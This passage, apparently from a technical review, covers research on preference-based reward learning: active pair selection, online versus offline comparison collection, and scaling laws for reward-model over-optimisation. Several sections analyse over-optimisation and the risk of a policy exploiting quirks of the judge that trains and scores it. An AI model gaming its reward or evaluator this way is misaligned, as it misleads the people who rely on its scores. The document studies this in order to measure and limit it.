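Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the choices. On average, the greedy rule's choices scored higher than those of every alternative at all three budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. The paper expresses each gain as a share of the alternative's advantage over picking a response at random. If random picks score 10, the alternative 10.2 and the greedy rule 10.25, the reported gain is 25%, although the score rose by only 0.05. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, and they leave open how a better reward model affects the final language model.

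### Evidence that random selection can do as well

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested whether the benefit depends on how the software estimates uncertainty. They compared five ways of doing so:

- An ensemble trains five separate networks.
- Dropout switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions.
- A Laplace approximation assumes that the plausible settings of the network form a bell curve around the best fit.
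- Last-layer sampling draws many plausible settings for the final layer only.
- Their own method, PreferenceEKF, tracks the plausible settings along 200 directions and updates them after each answer.

The tests covered 12 offline tasks, including running robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. For each task, the reward model started with eight labelled comparisons, then received 60 more from a pool of 150,000 pairs, chosen either at random or by information gain. The simulated teacher mislabelled roughly 5 to 15% of the comparisons. The researchers measured how much probability the reward model assigned to the correct answers on held-out comparisons (its log-likelihood), averaged over the course of learning.

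| Uncertainty estimate | Gain over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | Below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selecting pairs clearly helped the ensemble, helped the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling less, and failed with dropout. Zhou and Biyik conclude that PreferenceEKF performed about as well with selected pairs as with random ones.

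Even after its large gain from selection, the ensemble was 0.05 behind PreferenceEKF when both used selected pairs. Selection added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF, so PreferenceEKF with random pairs would still have beaten the ensemble with selected pairs by about 0.04. Changing how the reward model learned from the answers therefore did more than choosing the pairs well.

The benefit of selection also depended on the scoring rule. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, selection no longer helped PreferenceEKF or last-layer sampling. Entropy was the weakest rule overall, as one might expect, since it favours near ties. It had worked well in B-Pref, so its weakness may depend on how common near ties are in the pool and whether the labeller can report them.

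Better predictions did not lead to clearly better policies. Policies trained on the actively learned rewards earned similar returns with each uncertainty estimate, and they matched or fell slightly short of policies trained on the true reward. This part of the study compared the active versions with each other, so it doesn't show whether active selection improved the policies.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more negative result with language models. The experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, the software chose pairs either randomly or actively, and an AI judge labelled them. Both selection methods received the same number of labels.

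Their active rule first kept the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest implied reward gap. A response's implied reward depends on how much training has raised its probability. Unlike selection by disagreement or information gain, this rule favours pairs for which the model already predicts a clear winner. A wrong prediction on such a pair would lead to a large correction, but most of the predictions should be right. If the model correctly gives one response a 95% chance of winning, the answer provides only 0.29 bits of information on average.

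Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random selection in the experiments, which covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. They used four models of up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The main measure was how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to one from the model before preference training. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, both methods won about 50 to 60% of the time with a strong reward model as the judge, and active selection did worse than random selection with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round.

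Active selection did help the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model keep its scores on general benchmarks. With random selection and either of two judges, the model lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average stayed within half a point of where it began. The effect was much smaller for the Llama and Qwen models tested on the same task, and it did not produce higher win rates.

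Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current model are already relevant and varied enough for random pairs to work well. They tested only one selection rule, so their result doesn't rule out gains from other methods, such as training language models online with guidance from a reward model's uncertainty. They also used fixed labelling budgets. If performance had already levelled off at those budgets, the experiments would not have shown any saving at smaller ones.

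### Questions about behaviour the policy no longer produces

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different explanation for disappointing results from choosing pairs. Methods such as PEBBLE draw candidate pairs from stored past experience, so a pair may be very informative about the reward as a whole but show behaviour that the current policy never produces. For example, a comparison between two ways of falling over does little to help a robot learning to grip a block.

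One demonstration of the problem used a point that moves across a flat square towards a goal. PEBBLE received only eight comparisons, each between two five-step clips. Most of the clips chosen at random or by disagreement came from places that the current policy rarely visited. Choosing clips from the policy's latest behaviour led to much better performance.

Their remedy, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

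1. The software picks random pairs from recent trajectories only. On most tasks it uses the last ten, whereas the pool for PEBBLE held 100.
2. Half of the experience used to train the policy also comes from these recent trajectories, where the reward model should be most accurate.
3. The software cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips with the same label, which gives the reward model more training data.

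QPA needs only one reward model because it does not measure disagreement. The table shows average returns or success rates over five runs, with a perfect simulated teacher.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
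| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Cheetah running | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock door | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Open door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

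On two-legged walking, QPA did better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 150. On four-legged running, QPA with 600 comparisons roughly matched PEBBLE with 1,000. The robot-arm results are much weaker evidence, because the gains are only 4 to 7 percentage points while PEBBLE's standard deviations are about 40 points.

The full method's lead doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. SURF, a version of PEBBLE that also creates extra training data from labelled clips, scored 830 on two-legged walking with 150 comparisons, much closer to QPA's 862. But when Hu and colleagues added only the new selection rule to PEBBLE, performance still rose considerably on all three walking and running tasks they tested. In another test, the policies got worse when 20% or 50% of the pairs came from the whole history instead of recent behaviour.

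The full QPA method also did better than PEBBLE on the cheetah task with 100 answers from two people. The robot learned to run more naturally from their preferences than from the simulated teacher's, which depended only on forward speed and sometimes taught it to roll over.

A short proof supports the idea. If the reward model's average error is ε on the states and actions that the current policy produces, the error in judging that policy's value is at most

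$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, and α is the error from estimating long-term value. With γ = 0.99, the reward error can grow a hundredfold, so accuracy on current behaviour matters a lot. The bound does not include reward errors on other behaviour.

However, this concerns only how well the learner evaluates its current policy. To find a better policy, it has to try new behaviour, where the reward model may be wrong. QPA can correct such errors only while it keeps receiving labels on the latest behaviour. Hu and colleagues saw progress stall on some tasks after labelling stopped, even though the policy had earlier been ahead of the one trained on the true reward.

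Using only the most recent behaviour can also make the two clips in a pair too similar. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be why a pool of five trajectories did not always beat a pool of ten. Wu and Sun's algorithm addresses this by comparing the latest policy with an earlier one. The pool therefore needs to be recent enough to be relevant and varied enough to produce informative pairs.

### Choosing pairs that could change the policy

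In offline learning, the pairs can only come from behaviour that has already been recorded. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose these pairs in *OPRIDE* by what they could reveal about the best policy. They argue that disagreement-based methods such as OPRL can waste labels on parts of the task that a good policy would never visit.

OPRIDE trains several reward models and then fits a value function to each one. A value function estimates the total reward that the agent can still collect from a given point, so it accounts for where an action leads as well as its immediate reward. For trajectories A and B, and value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, the score is

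$$\big| \big(V_i(A)-V_j(A)\big) - \big(V_i(B)-V_j(B)\big) \big|$$

Suppose $V_i$ gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 5, while $V_j$ gives them 6 and 8. $V_i$ puts A ahead by 5 and $V_j$ puts B ahead by 2, so the score is 7. If the two value functions differed only by a constant, the score would be zero, which is correct because no comparison could reveal that constant.

The theoretical argument is that many different reward functions can lead to similar optimal values, so the learner has fewer possibilities to tell apart and should need fewer comparisons. Yang and colleagues prove an efficiency guarantee for a version of this strategy that compares pairs of plausible policies, and report strong results on Meta-World with as few as ten comparisons.

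The choice of pairs cannot fully explain those results. Ten answers provide at most ten bits of information, so most of what the policy learned must have come from the recordings and the offline learning algorithm. OPRIDE also gives less weight to future rewards where its value estimates disagree, which makes the policy less likely to exploit errors in the learned reward. This could improve performance even with randomly chosen pairs.

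### When selection has paid

Choosing pairs helped most clearly where the pool contained many pairs irrelevant to the current policy. PEBBLE's pool includes old behaviour, and restricting it to recent trajectories led to considerably better policies on three walking and running tasks. In the study by Oh and colleagues, the language models wrote new responses in every round, so even randomly chosen pairs came from the current policy. That may be why a more elaborate selection rule added little.

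Selecting pairs by uncertainty has helped when the method could distinguish pairs the reward model hadn't learned to rank from pairs that were nearly tied, and when the reward model was otherwise learning inefficiently. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, selecting pairs by information gain helped the ensemble a lot but barely helped their better-performing method. It therefore makes sense to improve the reward model's training before adding a selection rule, especially since longer training alone raised success so much in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

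For choosing pairs to help, the number of comparisons also has to be small enough that a shortage of labels limits performance. On two-legged walking, QPA's lead over PEBBLE shrank from 467 points at 60 comparisons to 291 at 150.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much time and money each label takes. At four seconds each, cutting 1,000 comparisons to 600 saves less than half an hour, or about $3 at the rate that Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017. That would rarely justify a selection rule that makes training many times slower. Such a rule is easier to justify if a doctor has to spend ten minutes on each comparison, because the same reduction would save almost 67 hours.

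Most of these experiments used simulated teachers, which can easily judge two nearly identical clips. People may find such pairs tiring or impossible to judge, so a rule that looks efficient in simulation could produce slow and unreliable answers. SENIOR addresses this by favouring clips with clear, contrasting movement. For a new task, random pairs from the policy's recent behaviour are an easy starting point, and a more complex rule is worth using only if it beats them in a small trial with the people who will supply the labels.

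## Is it better to collect comparisons during training than beforehand?

Comparisons collected beforehand cover only the starting policy's behaviour. As training changes the policy, the policy produces behaviour that nobody has compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. Training then pushes the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. With online collection, each new batch of comparisons comes from the current policy, so labellers can correct these errors.

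For the same number of comparisons, collecting them during training has usually led to better policies than collecting them beforehand. The measured advantage ranges from none to more than tenfold, and the largest figures come from experiments with simulated labellers that answer instantly.

### Early tests

Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of timing by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using 700 simulated answers per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. This is probably because a new agent loses almost every point, so the early clips rarely show a winning shot. The researchers concluded that labelling generally has to continue while the policy trains.

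*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a similar test with language models and human labellers, who picked the best of four texts. On two tasks about style, it made little difference whether the labels were collected before or during training. When the online and offline models were each trained on 5,000 labels, judges preferred the online model's text 50% of the time when the goal was a positive tone and 52% when it was vivid description. The starting model may already have written enough cheerful and vivid passages for the labellers to compare.

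When each model was trained on 60,000 labels, judges preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. But single runs vary a lot, and human labels made repeated runs too expensive. In the same evaluation, a model trained online with 30,000 labels beat one trained with 60,000 on 60% of the Reddit posts. Extra labels should not make summaries worse, so chance differences between runs can apparently produce gaps nearly as large as the one between online and offline training.

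### Why fresh behaviour can be more informative

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate how much online collection could save. They study direct preference optimisation, the training method that Oh and colleagues used. Their coverage factor C, like that of Zhu and colleagues, is large when the starting policy's responses rarely vary in the ways that the best policy's responses do. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the number of features, the comparisons needed are

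$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here ε is the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, and R is the maximum distance between the best parameters and the starting ones. In the worst case, C grows roughly as $e^R$. With R = 7 and ε = 0.1, C is about 1,100, so the formulas give 110,000 comparisons offline and 4,900 online.

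Collecting comparisons during training requires fewer of them because each update improves the coverage of the next batch. An offline learner keeps drawing from the same poorly matched behaviour, so poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons it needs to reach any given precision. An online learner needs the extra comparisons mainly in its early batches. It can't avoid them entirely, because the first batch must still contain about C comparisons before the policy can improve reliably.

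These results assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model. Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds can be enough if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of pairs chosen to vary every feature. The software can build this set before training, so some well-chosen offline data can replace many rounds of online collection.

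In experiments at Google DeepMind, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) finds a clear advantage for online methods that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain on its own. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing good responses.

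It also matters which model wrote the responses. In *CroCo* (2026), training the language model EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by another model, aya-3B, improved its results by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own responses gave better results in 10 of 14 settings. The responses from aya-3B worked well for training aya-3B itself, so they were not simply bad.

### Does the labelling schedule matter?

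Online methods must decide how many comparisons to request at each stage. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE with three schedules that had the same total budget, using a perfect simulated teacher and ten runs per schedule. The uniform schedule requested the same number of comparisons in every session. The decreasing schedule started with sessions twice that size and gradually shrank them, while the increasing schedule started with sessions half that size and gradually enlarged them. In most tasks, neither alternative gave a large gain over the uniform schedule.

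All three schedules collected labels throughout training, so this result is consistent with the Pong experiment. The result suggests that continuing to collect labels matters more than the exact rate.

A uniform schedule can still favour early behaviour if the software draws pairs from everything it has stored, because older clips have more chances to be chosen. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) calculates this bias. In a run that ends with 100 trajectories, a pair that becomes available with the 11th trajectory receives nine times as many labels on average as one that becomes available with the 51st. The paper proposes a schedule that corrects the imbalance. Drawing pairs only from recent behaviour, as Hu and colleagues did, also avoids the bias.

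Under the theory of Kim and colleagues, the best schedule could be one that Lee and colleagues did not test, with fewer comparisons in the middle of training than at either end. If the policy's parameters are a distance r from the best ones, the batch needed to shrink that distance by a fixed fraction is proportional to C(r)/r². If C(r) = $e^r$, this ratio is 22 at a distance of 7, 1.8 at a distance of 2, and 110 at a distance of 0.1. Early batches must be large because coverage is poor, and late ones because the remaining errors are small.

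### A first tenfold saving in language models

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons in batches of 32 and updated a reward model after each batch. They left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged throughout. It generated 100 responses to each prompt, and the software chose two of them to compare. To measure performance, they used the reward model to select the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, then had a simulated labeller compare that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

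The most efficient way to choose pairs was double Thompson sampling. The software trains ten versions of the reward model, draws one at random and takes the response it scores highest. It then draws versions until one scores a different response highest, and pairs the two, so both responses have some chance of being the best. This method matched the performance of 30,000 random pairs with about a tenth as many comparisons.

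The responses always came from the same language model, so the reduction in comparisons came from choosing pairs well, not from seeing an improved policy's behaviour. Choosing pairs this way still requires collecting labels in stages, because the reward model has to be trained on one batch before it can help choose the next.

All the curves levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model, a small network attached to the frozen language model. The software kept only the latest 3,200 comparisons for training, which may also have contributed.

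### Updating the language model as well

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) extended this work at Google DeepMind by training the language model too. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example responses but not from preferences. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for adjusting the methods and 1,000 for the final evaluation, covering writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects.

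The simulated labeller was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. It scored both responses and chose between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Responses shown to the labeller | When the models train |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | After all the labels have arrived |
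| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | From the starting weights again after every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | Two chosen at random from sixteen by the current policy | After every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | The most informative two of sixteen by the current policy | After every 64 comparisons |

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. To find the most informative one, the information-directed procedure adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each giving its own estimate of the reward. For every pair, the software calculates the probability that each network gives to the first response winning:

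$$\text{chosen pair} = \arg\max_{A,B}\ \operatorname{Var}_{z=1,\dots,100}\big[P_z(A \succ B)\big]$$

Lee and colleagues used this measure of disagreement in B-Pref. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Dwaracherla and colleagues had tested nearly the same rule. It worked very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, possibly because the rule used labels on responses already known to be poor. This problem may matter less when the policy improves, since fewer of its sixteen responses are then poor.

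### Preventing collapse

Frequent updates created another problem. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got abruptly worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant c, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that trains the policy:

$$\text{signal for A} = P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2} + c$$

A positive signal makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of beating B, the signals without the nudge are 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. Adding a nudge of c = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, raises them to 0.25 and −0.15.

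The nudge therefore reinforces good responses more strongly and penalizes bad ones less. This may help because making a response less likely does not determine what the model will write instead, so repeated negative signals can make its text deteriorate. Lowering the learning rate or going back to a version from before the collapse also avoided the problem, but produced worse policies.

The reward model also let the policy learn more from each label. After every 64 comparisons, the model supplied training signals for those prompts and for 64 others that the labeller had never seen. A policy trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, did only somewhat better than the offline method.

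### The tenfold result and the thousandfold projection

The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that the offline procedure reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated labeller would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's. The periodic and online procedures also did much better than the offline one.

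The paper's most striking claim is that one million comparisons with the new method would be worth one billion offline. This 1,000-fold saving is a projection. The researchers fitted the following curve to the results of each method, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The win rate w is 50% when n = a and approaches 100% as n grows, at a rate set by the constant b. With b = 0.1, ten times as many comparisons would raise a 70% win rate to about 76%. If the offline curve were that flat, a method that needed a tenth as many labels would raise the win rate by only about six percentage points at the same label budget.

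To find the saving, set the two curves equal. If the offline method has constants $a_1$ and $b_1$ and the new method has $a_2$ and $b_2$, the offline method needs

$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_1\left(\frac{n}{a_2}\right)^{b_2/b_1}$$

comparisons to match the new method with n. The text of the paper does not give the constants, but the two headline figures imply the ratio of the exponents. Going from 20,000 to one million comparisons multiplies n by 50, while the offline equivalent rises from about 200,000 to one billion, or 5,000-fold. This requires $b_2/b_1$ to be about 2.2.

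The projection is very sensitive to this ratio, so small errors in the fitted curves change it greatly. Starting from the same tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons, a ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230-fold at one million, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500-fold.

The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of training prompts in the study, and assumes that both methods keep improving towards a 100% win rate. If the offline method levelled off below the new method's result, no number of offline comparisons would match it. If the new method levelled off soon after 20,000 comparisons, the saving could stay close to tenfold.

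### How strong is the evidence?

The tenfold saving was measured, but the same simulated labeller supplied the training answers and scored the final policies. A policy that learned to exploit the labeller's quirks would therefore get a higher score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already warned in 2019 against relying on the same group of people to train and evaluate a model. Asghari and colleagues kept the evaluation prompts separate, which tests whether the policy performs well on new questions but not whether another judge would agree with the scores.

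The labeller was also unusually easy to model because it exactly followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model assumes, and applied the same standards to every prompt. A large group of people would disagree with each other in less regular ways.

The choice of baseline also makes the saving look larger. Developers often collect comparisons periodically, so the periodic procedure is a more realistic baseline than the offline one. It did much better than the offline procedure overall, but its first update came only after 25,600 comparisons. At 20,000, the labeller was still comparing responses from the starting model, so the headline comparison is weak evidence of how the new method would perform against a periodic one with shorter intervals.

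Outside researchers cannot easily check these points because the prompts came from an internal collection, and Asghari and colleagues say their aim was "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) provides the nearest independent evidence. Its method also collects comparisons from the current policy and trains several reward models. The labeller compares responses only for prompts on which these models disagree about the best response, and the reward models label the rest. The table compares this method with online direct preference optimisation, in which the labeller compares a random pair of responses for every prompt. Performance is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test whose judge is separate from the training labeller.

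| Language model | AERO | Random online pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.6% with 6,600 labels | 40.5% with 38,400 labels |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% with 6,800 labels | 12.9% with 64,000 labels |

These figures are savings of about sixfold and ninefold, though each comes from a single run. On a smaller Llama model, AERO's results were too close to those of two other exploration methods for Singhal and colleagues to name a winner. When they chose the same share of prompts for labelling at random, the win rate at a given number of labels was lower in all three runs.

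The reduction in labels is notable because Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from actively choosing pairs in similar online training. However, every method in the AERO experiments collected its comparisons online, so the results support being selective about which pairs to label but do not test online against offline collection. The training labels also came from a reward model that always labeled a given pair the same way, not from people.

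### The cost of asking during training

An online method has to wait for answers before each update. At 64 comparisons per update, collecting 20,000 comparisons takes about 313 rounds. If each batch took people an hour, the labelling alone would take 13 days of round-the-clock work, and expensive computers would sit idle for much of that time. An offline project could send out all 20,000 comparisons at once. Online collection also uses more computing per label, because Asghari and colleagues' online procedures generated 2,048 responses for every 64 comparisons.

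Sending comparisons to labellers in larger batches reduces the time spent waiting for answers. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) suggests freezing the policy while a batch of pairs accumulates, then sending the whole batch to the labellers. The 2019 experiments on summarising instead kept a queue of at least 1,000 requests for labellers, and paused training only when the answers fell behind schedule. Some of the answers therefore concerned a slightly older policy, but labelling and training could happen at the same time.

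The right batch size depends on how much delay and retraining a project can accept. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic collection improves more with shorter intervals, but each interval requires another round of training. More exploration can also temporarily lower performance. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), performance fell in the second of three rounds before recovering in the third, so a project that stopped after two could have ended up with a worse model.

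For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than one million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using improved versions of the model to write the responses in later batches. As the model improved, labellers increasingly rated the two responses as almost equally good or said they were unsure. Later labels may therefore have been less informative, even though they applied to the latest models' responses.

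## How does performance grow with the number of comparisons in language models?

Language-model projects use far more comparisons than robot projects, from a few thousand to the million or more that Meta collected for Llama 2. Larger datasets generally give better reward models, but the language model's final performance also depends on how strongly the developer optimises it against the reward model. A plot of performance against the number of comparisons is hard to interpret unless it separates these two effects.

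### Over-optimisation

Optimising a policy further against an imperfect reward model first raises the true reward and then lowers it, a decline researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses without errors, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.

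The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses, and the software keeps the one with the highest learned reward. In one test, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the software kept "A sponge", which had a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it kept a description of a tornado, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it kept a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. Results for a single question are erratic like this, but the average gold reward over many questions rises and falls smoothly as n grows.

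To measure how far optimisation has gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence K between the new policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. If every response had become 100 times likelier, K would be log 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, K is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for √K, they found that the gain in gold reward follows

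$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The second formula applies to reinforcement learning, which needs a much larger K than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. In both formulas, α governs the early rise and β the later decline. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when K = 6.25, or about 1,400 responses, and falls back to zero at K = 25. Halving β would double the peak gain.

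Random noise in the learned reward can't explain the decline. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, then responses that score two points above the mean are, on average, truly one point above it. Further optimisation would therefore still raise the true reward, at half the rate of the learned reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

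### What Gao and colleagues found about dataset size

More comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686, while training on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, although longer training on the same labels had helped greatly in Choi and colleagues' robot-arm tasks.

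Gao and colleagues could not give a formula for this improvement. The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but the effect of dataset size was "not as cleanly described". Their results showed that more comparisons help, but not how much improvement to expect from, say, ten times as many.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" calculates what retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons might add. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from eight to sixteen. The paper does not test this prediction.

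### A limit that grows with the square root of a logarithm

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for the missing relationship. In their mathematical model, there is a large collection of possible responses, and the true rewards of these responses are independent draws from a bell curve. The policy sees the comparisons, receives a prompt and picks a response. Its average gain in true reward, Δ, is at most

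$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The symbols are:

- σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses.
- K is the divergence budget, the furthest the policy may move from the starting policy.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the fraction of all responses that would be suitable answers to a given prompt. It roughly represents how well comparisons made for some prompts carry over to others.

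The logarithm is natural, and the smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer therefore gains nothing from a larger K when comparisons are too few, or from more comparisons when K is too small.

The first term comes from a general inequality about how much a change of policy can raise an average. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so the rewards of its responses follow the original bell curve. For any positive number t, a policy with divergence K from it can gain at most

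$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This matches the early part of the curves Gao and colleagues measured, where the gain grows in proportion to √K.

The second term comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt on average. Since all the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, and picking one of those others gains nothing on average. So the policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM suitable responses in the data. The extra 1 in the formula allows for picking a response outside the data when none of these is any good.

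If the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N responses is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. This limit grows slowly with N because very good responses are rare. About one response in 740 is more than 3σ above the mean, one in 32,000 is more than 4σ above, and one in 3.5 million is more than 5σ above.

The table shows the limit set by the number of comparisons, assuming that K is large enough not to matter.

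| Comparisons | Limit if p = 1 | Limit if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 4.5σ |

With p = 1, each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the limit by about half a standard deviation. Doubling the limit from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons.

These numbers are upper bounds, so actual performance may be lower. Aouad and colleagues describe a strategy that comes within a constant factor of the bound, which shows that the best achievable gain grows at roughly the same rate as the bound. With M comparisons, the strategy takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once. With a million comparisons and p = 1, it ranks 1,414 responses, and the best of them is on average about 3.3σ above the mean, compared with the upper bound of 5.4σ. If labellers make Bradley-Terry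 errors, the same upper bound holds, but the strategy's guaranteed gain is smaller.

The formula also gives a rule for how far to optimise. K should grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3. In best-of-n sampling, this means choosing from about ten times as many responses.

### Testing the law on reward models

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, about a third of them on coding, and had a small language model write 600 responses to each. The gold reward model then labelled 300 separate pairs per prompt. They built datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts one after another, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them.

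For the evaluation, the same language model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-n sampling with many values of n and recorded the highest average gold reward that each reward model achieved. They fitted four curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the results of ten reward models trained on different numbers of comparisons. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each curve accounts for.

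| Reward model | Labels | f = √(log M) | f = log M | f = √M | f = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Error-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The noisy labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the error-free labels. With error-free labels, the square-root-of-log curve also fitted the larger reward models well, with an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7B model and 0.972 for the 4B model.

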